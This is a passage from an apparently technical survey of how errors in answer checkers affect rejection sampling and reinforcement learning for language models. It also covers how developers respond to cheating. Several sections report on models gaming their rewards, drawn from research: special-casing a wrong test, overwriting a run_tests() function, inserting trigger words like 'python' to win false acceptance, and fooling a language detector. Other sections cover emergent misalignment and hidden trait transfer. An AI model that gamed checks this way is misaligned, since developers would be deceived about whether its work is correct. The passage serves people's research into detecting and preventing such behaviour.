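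Sampling hard problems more can also add wrong answers. In the earlier example with 2,000 problems, suppose the developer keeps sampling the hard problems until those problems have as many accepted answers as the easy ones. With the lenient check, 85% of the additional accepted answers would be wrong, and the share of right answers in the whole dataset would fall from 94% to about 57%. Sampling hard problems more worked in *DART-Math* because comparing a mathematical answer with a key rarely accepts a wrong one, although right answers can still follow from faulty reasoning. For code with weak tests, a developer should strengthen the tests on hard problems before sampling more attempts at them.

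### Learning from rejected attempts

A failed attempt can show a model what a mistake looks like and how to recover from it. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* places failed attempts before a right answer in one long training example, with a short prompt to reflect after each. The model learns to predict the whole sequence, including the mistakes, but always sees them followed by a correction. By contrast, the method that kept faulty coding steps only as context did not train the model to produce them.

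The number of failed attempts in each example depends on how often the original model failed and how many different wrong answers it gave. If it never failed, the example contains only the right answer, as in ordinary rejection sampling. The researchers trained models with and without the failed attempts, using the same problems and right answers. With 15,000 problems, adding the failed attempts raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on six tests from 27.9% to 34.0%, and DeepSeekMath 7B's by 3 percentage points. With 100,000 problems, the gains were about 3 points for Llama and 2 for DeepSeekMath.

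The variety of the failures mattered as well as their number. With the same number per example, failures with different wrong answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for repeated versions of the most common mistake. Some of the overall gain may come from more training text, since the combined examples are longer. The method also can't recover the hardest problems, because it leaves out any with no right answer in 16 attempts.

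### Correct answers that teach cheating

So far, an accepted answer has counted as a good signal if it is right. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini only on honest solutions. They gave it coding problems with several tests, one of which expected a wrong result. The only way to pass every test was to cheat by writing a special case for that one.

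The researchers built the dataset in four steps:

1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It did so in 28% of its solutions.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem and selected honest ones.
3. A model judge removed any remaining cheats, and a manual check found two or three more that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
4. They removed the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions.

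The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the instruction stayed in the training prompts, fine-tuning on the same solutions made the model cheat less.

Each solution included the model's written reasoning, which often came closer to cheating than the code did. In half of the examples the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In some, it considered writing a special case and then decided against it. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to think about cheating even when nobody had asked it to, and that this sometimes led it to cheat.

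#### The dispute over the cause

Another possibility is that the honest solutions carried hidden traces of the original instruction that only a closely related model could pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in, so traces that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up can't be the whole cause. They may have contributed, since the effect was strongest in that model. Training without the instruction increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training.

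In the online discussion of the results, one reader suggested that the filter itself was partly responsible. If it removed the problems where cheating was easiest, the remaining examples would come from problems where a model inclined to cheat could do little more than talk about cheating. Azarbal replied that choosing from ten solutions had often preserved an honest example even for problems with a lot of cheating. This reduces the selection effect but doesn't eliminate it.

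Another reader objected to one of the main comparisons. The researchers had reported that training on honest solutions without the instruction caused nearly as much cheating as training on only cheats. But they left the instruction in the prompts for the cheating dataset, so the model trained on it could learn to cheat only when told to. The comparison therefore makes the honest solutions look more harmful than they were.

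If training on the code without the reasoning made the extra cheating disappear, the reasoning would be the likely cause, and a developer could filter it or leave it out. Azarbal agreed that this would be a useful test but hadn't run it. The evidence comes from one small dataset and one kind of task, and the researchers say this mechanism almost certainly isn't why leading models cheat today.

#### Changing the prompt in the other direction

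The experiment is still relevant to ordinary practice because developers often add instructions to get better answers, then remove them for training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment does this so that a model will follow a safety specification even when the specification is not in its prompt. The behavior an instruction encourages matters as much as whether the answers pass the check.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), reversed the change. They sampled answers with prompts that were neutral or discouraged bad behaviour, then trained the model on those answers with more permissive prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and the researchers selected the one that scored best on an easily exploited metric. Fine-tuning on the selected answers taught the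 model to exploit such metrics whenever the sampling and training prompts were the same, even if both discouraged the behaviour. When the training prompts were more permissive than the sampling prompts, the model exploited the metrics less than it had before fine-tuning.

Changing the prompts offers some protection when a developer knows that a filter admits bad signals but can't fix the filter. It makes training less effective when the filter already works well. In a reinforcement learning experiment with a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while training with changed prompts reduced it only to 6.0%. The method also slightly weakened the models' ability to follow instructions in some tests.

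### Taking answers from a model that has learned to cheat

A model that learns to cheat can also become less trustworthy in general, which is a concern if a developer then uses it to write training data. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to exploit coding tests during reinforcement learning later misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models.

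In one version, they described the possible cheats in the prompt but asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most settings. Misalignment rose slightly in most of them, and even the most misaligned runs averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% across the tests. In another version, they taught the models about the cheats beforehand with about 70,000 invented documents. The two GPT-OSS models didn't learn to cheat, but both Olmo models did, and their average misalignment ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%.

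Most of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague. The worst model misbehaved in 65% of trials on that test but in no more than 5.5% on any of three others. The comparison models, which had the same training but no opportunity to cheat, also drifted slightly towards misalignment in one case. Golechha and colleagues describe the cheating as consistent and the resulting misalignment as inconsistent.

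*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is another independent replication, with four or five training runs for each condition. Learning to cheat increased misalignment both when the prompt described the cheats and when the models had learned about them from documents. In the prompted version, training in environments that were harder to exploit reduced misalignment, and so did inoculation prompting, which had given unclear results at the UK institute.

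Suppose a developer samples solutions from such a model, removes every one that cheats and trains another model on the rest. The remaining solutions can all be correct and honest, and would then pass a check of the code. Training on them could still be unsafe if they transmit the first model's other tendencies to the second.

### Hidden transmission between related models

Some experiments suggest that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design, a prompt gives a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and the teacher continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. *Subliminal Learning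 Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses the same design with 10,000 examples and filters out any visible reference to the trait before training.

The effect isn't limited to numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that earlier work also found it in code and written reasoning, the kinds of data that rejection sampling usually produces. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested ordinary sentences by having a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrase them. Strict filters removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students still became 19.1 percentage points more likely to favour dolphins when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and 18.1 points more likely when it contradicted the teacher's preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. Filtering by content could hardly have caught this, since the text was either unrelated to the trait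 or opposed to it.

However, the effect is unreliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that fewer than 20% of 25 runs with five models produced it, so the researchers dropped it from their study. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the effect, but its strength varied with the trait, the task and the model, and one model, Ministral, didn't show it.

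Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect to the student learning to copy a steering vector, a consistent shift in a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer who updates all the parameters may face little risk. But some of the clearest results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it works.

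According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the most consistent finding is that traits pass from teacher to student best when both come from the same original model. Rejection sampling often uses this arrangement. A model that learns from its own answers to unchanged prompts has no new trait to pick up. The risk arises when the answers come from a version of the model with an added instruction or further training, as when a developer uses a model after reinforcement learning to write training data for an earlier version.

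No correctness threshold can remove this risk, because the check doesn't test for the trait. A developer can instead record which model and prompt produced each answer, and test that model for unwanted behaviour before using its output, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommends. If the tests find a problem, taking the answers from an unrelated model is probably safer than filtering more strictly. Switching models won't help with unwanted reasoning that is visible in the text, which affected several different models in the experiment with honest code.

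## Reinforcement learning with a checker that makes errors

Rejection sampling discards answers that fail a check, but RLVR trains the model to avoid them, so wrongly rejecting a correct answer trains the model not to give it. Models can still learn well from checkers that make many errors, as long as the models can't learn to exploit those errors.

### How GRPO treats a right answer marked wrong

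GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same problem, usually between 4 and 16, and turns each answer's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The effect grows with the size of the advantage.

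Suppose four of eight answers are right. With a perfect checker, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If the checker rejects one of the right answers, the average reward falls to 3/8. The three accepted answers then get +1.29 each, and all five rejected answers get −0.77, including the right one. Training pushes the model away from that answer about three-quarters as hard as it should have pushed towards it. If the developer had dropped the answer instead, it would not have pushed the model either way.

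The harm from one error also depends on the rest of the group. The table shows four cases with groups of eight.

| Answers in the group | Checker's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 7 wrong | Rejects the right one | None, because all rewards are 0 |
| 8 wrong | Accepts one | Pushes towards that answer at +2.65 |
| 8 right | Rejects one | Pushes away from that answer at −2.65 |
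| 7 right, 1 wrong | Accepts the wrong one | None, because all rewards are 1 |

Admitting a wrong answer does more harm than losing a right one on hard problems, but less harm on easy ones.

### Why the sign of Youden's J sets the direction

*Rate or Fate?* works out what happens over many groups when the checker's errors are random, meaning they depend only on whether an answer is right. As before, p is the model's success rate on a problem. The checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, so Youden's J is t − f.

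A right answer earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so the average reward is q = p · t + (1 − p) · f. The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is √(q(1 − q)). Substituting these into the formula for the advantage gives

average advantage of a right answer = (t − q) / σ = (1 − p) · J / σ

average advantage of a wrong answer = (f − q) / σ = −p · J / σ

The gap between the two is J/σ. Since σ is always positive, the sign of J decides which kind of answer becomes more likely. The paper then treats the model as choosing between a right and a wrong answer, which gives the speed of learning:

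change in p per step = η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p rises towards 1. If J is 0, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often and p has no tendency to move. If J is negative, p falls towards 0. Learning is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, and a model that never solves a problem can't start learning it this way.

As long as J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. According to the paper, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. The increase is exactly twofold for a problem the model solves half the time, if the checker makes each type of error at a rate of 25%. On a problem the model solves 10% of the time, the same checker slows learning to about a third of the normal speed, because the errors also increase σ.

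The result also assumes that only the rewards influence how the model changes. Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The paper shows that p then settles where this penalty balances the push from the rewards. That point depends on J, and longer training doesn't close the gap.

### What J leaves out

A developer whose checker has an adjustable threshold might choose the threshold with the highest J. That threshold is the point on the ROC curve where the slope is 1, whatever the cost ratio.

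Under the earlier rule, the best slope is π · k / (1 − π), where π is the share of answers that are wrong. A slope of 1 is therefore best only if losing a right answer does nine times as much harm as admitting a wrong one when 90% of answers are wrong, and only if admitting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as losing a right one when 10% are wrong. A developer who always maximises J changes the implied ratio of the two harms as the model improves, perhaps without noticing.

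Maximising J is reasonable if errors are random and the developer mainly cares about speed. It can reverse the advice for rejection sampling, where the strict check in the earlier example gave cleaner data than the lenient one. The lenient check has a J of 0.85 (90% − 5%) and the strict one has a J of 0.44 (45% − 1%). In GRPO, the model would learn about 1.6 times as fast with the lenient check as with the strict one on a problem it solves half the time, and 1.3 times as fast on one it solves 10% of the time.

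But J measures only how many wrong answers the checker accepts, so a harmless arithmetic slip counts the same as a cheat the model could repeat on every problem.

### Experiments with random errors

*Rate or Fate?* tests the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with the verdicts of the test suites flipped at random. Accuracy was measured on 594 other problems without the flips. Each result is an average of five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved 12.8% of the problems before training.

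| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Models improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. None of the models trained with checker errors caught up with the one trained without them, and the runs were too short to show whether they eventually would.

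The two rows with a J of 0.3 are the paper's evidence that admitting wrong answers is worse than losing right ones. The paper links this difference to its predictions for late training, but those predictions imply the opposite. Once nearly all answers are right, the remaining error should shrink faster if the checker never rejects a right answer.

The early stage of training explains the result better. At a success rate of 12.8%, the formula predicts that learning will be about 2.3 times as fast when the checker's only errors are rejecting right answers as when its only errors are accepting wrong ones, because σ is smaller. With groups of eight, as in this experiment, the ratio falls to about 1.25 because many groups earn no reward. The order reverses once the model solves more than half of the problems. So the experiment supports treating rejected right answers as the milder error only while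 a model is still mostly wrong.

#### Errors that affect a whole group

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested whether the way random errors are grouped matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, using groups of 16 answers. The reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of the results in four ways and recorded each model's best score on 90 other problems.

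| What each flip changed | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| One test, for every answer in the group | 0.893 |
| Every test, for every answer in the group | 0.891 |
| Every test, for one answer | 0.864 |
| One test, for one answer | 0.854 |

Flipping the results for a whole group did less harm than flipping them for single answers. When every result in a group flips, each advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens to 10% of groups, 90% push the model in the right direction and 10% push it in the opposite one, which leaves 80% of the signal on average. Flipping single answers instead mixes up the ranking within each group. Most of these settings were run only once or twice, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

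The claim in the paper's title is based mainly on experiments with whole-group flips, which Plesner and colleagues tested with three to six runs at each flip rate. Late in training, the average score was 0.6 percentage points below normal at a flip rate of 20%, 2.0 points below at 30% and 8.4 points below at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and doesn't account for the small number of test problems. They say their results don't establish a safe error rate.

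The experiments also covered 25 combinations of the two error rates, but these can't show which error is worse. In each group of answers, the checker rejected either all the right answers or none of them, and accepted either all the wrong answers or none of them. If it makes only one of these errors, every answer gets the same reward and the group provides no training signal. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the overall training signal unchanged.

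Real judges did worse than random flips might suggest. When a 4-billion-parameter judge predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct work, so the smaller one's weakness was accepting too much bad work. There was only one run with each judge.

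### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A real checker usually makes the same mistake on the same kind of answer. It might reject every fraction written as a decimal, or accept any answer that contains a certain phrase. A model can learn to avoid or trigger these repeatable errors, but not random ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract chains of decimal numbers, a task whose answers are easy to check exactly. They then built specific faults into the checker. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved on its first attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

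| Checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
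| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Repeatable rejections mostly delayed learning. The models stopped using the format the checker rejected and then improved much as usual. In a more extreme version of this test, the checker rejected English. Qwen, the model mentioned earlier, switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words.

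Egashira and colleagues call this a delay because the models still learned arithmetic, but for a developer who wanted answers in English, it would be a distortion. Measuring only accuracy can therefore understate the harm from repeatable rejections. Rejections that cover a whole subject do more damage, because the model can't avoid them by changing its style and gets no useful signal on that subject.

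False acceptances did far more harm when the models could reproduce them. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the right one, the models soon produced such answers almost every time. Nearly every answer then earned a reward, which left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising.

#### Why one word was so much worse than another

The trigger "Certainly" also caused a plateau. The models learned to open with the word and then mostly worked through the problem properly. With "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output. They never ran any code, so the answers were nearly always wrong, and accuracy collapsed.

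Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage. For a trigger, it is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have if the checker made no errors:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger

Suppose a model solves 20% of problems. With a perfect checker, a right answer has an advantage of about +2 and a wrong one about −0.5. If answers that contain some phrase are right 40% of the time, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.5. If they are right only 5% of the time, it is about −0.38. Rewarding the phrase reinforces a habit that goes with better-than-average answers in the first case and worse-than-average answers in the second.

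The researchers tested this by training 51 models, each with a different short trigger phrase. How common the phrase was before training also mattered, as these four examples show.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
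| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" eventually repeated its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative advantage usually disappeared before the model learned to exploit them. Phrases with a positive advantage spread even when they were rare, because training already favoured the right answers that contained them.

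The checker's initial error rate therefore predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that wrongly accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it started with fewer errors, because it taught the models to aim too high or too low. The initial J is also a poor predictor, since a rare trigger barely affects J at the start, but f approaches 100% once the model uses the trigger every time.

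The outcome also depended on the model and on how reliably the trigger worked. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during training, so that fault did it no harm. When "python" worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. If a developer can't remove such a fault, making it less reliable may be enough to keep models from exploiting it.

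These faults were artificial, but real judges have similar ones. In one study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, a judge tended to accept answers that opened as if reasoning were about to follow, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

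### When losing right answers does more harm

The results for OLMo suggest that losing good signals can do substantial harm. When the errors were random, rejecting half of the right answers reduced its accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, while accepting half of the wrong ones reduced it by 6.1. This fits the formula from *Rate or Fate?*, which predicts that losing right answers slows learning more once a model solves most problems. Qwen showed a small difference in the opposite direction, so the formula doesn't explain all of the results.

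Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, found the same asymmetry as in OLMo. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a checker that made random errors of both kinds. Rejecting more right answers lowered accuracy faster than accepting more wrong ones. The formula predicts this result too, if the models already solved many of these problems.

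They also tested whether more computing power could make up for a worse checker, by sampling more answers per problem. Each increase helped less than the last, and the gap in accuracy remained. This suggests that developers can't fully compensate for a poor checker with larger groups of answers. It doesn't directly refute the prediction that random errors only slow learning, because sampling more answers per problem isn't the same as training for longer.

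#### Right answers in the wrong format

The strongest evidence about a real checker comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the audit mentioned earlier. It found that 38.5% of the answers that a common rule-based checker rejected were right. (The abstract gives the impression that the figure covers all answers.) The researchers counted a rejected answer as right only if two language models agreed that it was. When they checked 200 of these by hand, they found one mistake. The checker most often rejected right answers because of words in the answer, formatting or different notation for the same thing.

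These errors were especially harmful early in training. The checker found no right answer for about 50% of the problems, but the model had failed to solve only about 35%. It had solved roughly 15% of the problems at least once and learned nothing from them, because every answer in the group earned 0. These were hard problems, where a rare right answer is most useful.

The remedy was TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks the rejected answers. It increased the compute needed for training by about 6%. The table compares training with and without TinyV.

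| Model and checker | Problems with hard-to-check answers | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

The average score rose by 2.6 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second, mostly because of the test in the first column. On the other three tests, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The researchers had chosen training problems whose correct answers were prone to being wrongly rejected, which favours TinyV. But they scored those three tests with the rule-based checker, which may have hidden some improvement.

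A developer might try to avoid the checker's errors by training only on questions with answers that are easy to check. When Xu, Li and colleagues tried this with a different dataset, the two models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on problems with hard-to-check answers, worse than when they were trained on hard-to-check problems with the faulty checker. The datasets may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that leaving out whole kinds of problem can do more harm than the checker's errors.

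### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Some researchers conclude that RLVR tolerates a great deal of error, and others that errors ruin it. Gupta and Joshi argue that these studies mostly tested different kinds of error. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a standard mathematics test when 40% of the questions had their rewards flipped at random, compared with 75.9% without flips. In another, the researchers replaced answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. Scores fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

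Wrong keys of this second kind are worse than random flips because the model already tends to give those answers, so the checker keeps rewarding the same mistake. Unlike a trigger word, though, a wrong key for one question doesn't help the model earn rewards on others, so accuracy falls gradually instead of collapsing. Other repeatable errors may do no visible harm. For example, the leaky coding tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems.

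The training setup explains some of the remaining disagreement. In one study, randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, but the study used a fixed amount of training, a KL penalty and no clipping (a limit on how far one update can move the model). Adding clipping back recovered about 6 points. The model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although a J of 0.4 predicted only slower learning.

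Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Random rewards have a J of 0, so they should have produced no systematic gain. Llama and OLMo 2 gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved. The model may have seen the test problems in pretraining, or the clipping may have strengthened behaviors that already worked. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so findings that noise is harmless may partly reflect how Qwen models respond to random rewards.

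Gupta and Joshi also state that admitting wrong answers does more harm than losing right ones at the same J. They base this on the single comparison at a J of 0.3, from a model that was mostly wrong throughout. The results from OLMo and from Mitsuhashi and colleagues show that the claim doesn't hold generally for random errors. The case for treating admitted wrong answers as the worse error rests mainly on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

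Rule-based checkers, which compare an answer with a key, mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

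### Matching the remedy to the error

#### Rechecking only the rejected answers

A second checker that sees only rejected answers, as TinyV does, can recover lost right answers but can't lose any more. The price is that it may admit wrong answers. If it accepts a share a of the right answers it sees and a share b of the wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the first checker's, the combined rates are

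new t = t + (1 − t) · a

new f = f + (1 − f) · b

The second checker receives few right answers and nearly all the wrong ones, so b has to be very low. Suppose the developer used the language model from the last example to recheck the rule-based checker's rejections. The share of right answers accepted would rise from 90% to 98%, but the share of wrong answers accepted would rise from 0% to 34%, so J would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. To improve J, the second checker would have to accept fewer than about 9% of the wrong answers.

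It also matters which wrong answers the checker accepts, since even a few could give the model a trigger to exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that the TinyV paper doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. If the first checker's errors are mostly wrong answers it accepts, as with weak tests, the developer should recheck the accepted answers rather than the rejected ones.

#### Correcting for known error rates

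If a developer knows both t and f, a simple formula makes the average reward correct again:

corrected reward = (reward − f) / (t − f)

For a checker that accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones, the reward is 1 for a pass and −2.33 for a fail. A wrong answer then receives 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2.33 = 0 on average, as it should. The penalty is large because a failure is very informative when the checker passes nearly everything. But as J, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, shrinks, the rewards vary more and training becomes noisier.

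GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for rewards of 0 and 1 as for −2.33 and 1. Developers therefore have to apply the correction after calculating the advantages. Egashira and colleagues say one such correction effectively changes the learning rate, which would explain why it helps when errors only slow training.

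A milder version needs only the share of right answers that the checker rejects. A developer can estimate this during training by sending about 10% of the rejections to a small model. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected right answers in certain formats. With real checkers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards. It failed when the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either version against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

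#### Learning only from failures

Sometimes failing a check is strong evidence that an answer is wrong, but passing proves little. For example, a program that fails a valid test has a bug, but a program can pass three tests and still have several. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* for coding tests, logic puzzles and a language model looking for errors in its own mathematics. Between 96% and 100% of rejected answers were wrong, but so were 20% to 78% of accepted ones.

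Their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. This raises a difficulty, because knowing what to avoid doesn't tell the model what to do instead. NOPO handles it in two ways:

- It multiplies the push by the share of the group's answers that passed. If none passed, the group has no effect.
- It weakens the push once a rejected answer has become less likely than it was under the original model.

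The researchers compared NOPO with GRPO on five benchmarks, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. Qwen3-4B solved 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. Qwen3-8B solved 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. NOPO also transferred better. After training on one set of coding problems with NOPO, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 29.5% on three other sets. With GRPO, it solved 23.3%, slightly less than before training.

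The result was very different with only one attempt. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the smaller model solved 25.0% before training, 37.2% after GRPO and 26.9% after NOPO. On LiveCodeBench, it did slightly worse after NOPO than before training. NOPO preserves a wide range of approaches, which helps when a developer can sample many answers and pick a good one. Most users see only one answer, and for them GRPO did better even though about a fifth of the accepted programs were wrong. J helps explain this, since it was 0.91 for the CodeContests tests, which passed all correct programs and caught 91% of wrong ones.

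NOPO also depends on the checker being right when it rejects an answer. It would be a poor match for the mathematics checker in the TinyV study, which rejected many correct answers. Training would push the model away from those answers, with no reward for accepted ones to offset this.

#### Using a trusted check some of the time

A developer may have an accurate checker that is too expensive to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues alternated a perfect checker with a faulty one. When they used the perfect checker once every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was, in most cases, only delayed. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use the perfect checker every second step.

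In most cases, accuracy recovered, but the models kept using the trigger, a habit they had learned from the faulty checker. Once they learned to combine the trigger with right answers, the faulty checker accepted everything and so gave no training signal. Nearly all the learning then came from the steps with the perfect checker.

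## Dropping or penalising episodes flagged as cheating

A developer who can't fix a faulty checker straight away can add a monitor, which is a separate rule, classifier or model that looks for cheating in each episode (one attempt at a task). The developer can then drop flagged episodes from the update (screening) or keep them but lower their reward (a penalty). If the monitor flags an episode by mistake, screening loses a good signal, while a penalty can turn it into a bad one.

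### What each response does to a GRPO update

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a coding problem. Two are honest and correct, two cheat by overwriting the tests, and four are honest but wrong. An answer earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The table shows the advantage of each kind of answer when the monitor flags only the two cheats.

| Answer | No monitor | Screening | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
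|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Cheat | +1.00 | none | −0.58 | −1.41 |
| Honest but wrong | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.58 | 0 |

Screening takes the cheats out of the group's average and standard deviation, so the reward pushes the model neither towards nor away from them. A penalty of 1, equal to the reward for passing, gives a cheat the same reward as an honest failure. That discourages cheating here because the group also contains right answers. Without them, every reward would be 0 and the penalty would not discourage cheating. A penalty of 2 gives a cheat a reward of -1, which is lower than the reward for an honest failure.

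A wrong flag does more damage when the flagged episode is penalised than when it is dropped. Suppose another group has two right answers, six wrong ones and no cheats, and the monitor flags one of the right answers. Dropping it pushes the model harder towards the other right answer, which recovers some of the loss. Penalising it pushes the model away from a right answer, with an advantage of −0.38 for a penalty of 1 and −2 for a penalty of 2. If the monitor had instead flagged one of the wrong answers, which were all honest failures, a penalty of 1 would have pushed the model away from it nine times as hard as from each of the other five, although it was no worse.

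### An experiment with tests that a model could overwrite

In *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, Wong, Engels and Nanda compared dropping flagged episodes with penalising them. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the site LeetCode. A correct solution earned 3 points, and the right format earned another 0.5. They told the model in each prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but not that it could replace this function by defining its own with the same name. An answer counted as a cheat only if it passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones.

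Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. Without intervention, the model found the loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem but also replaced the tests.

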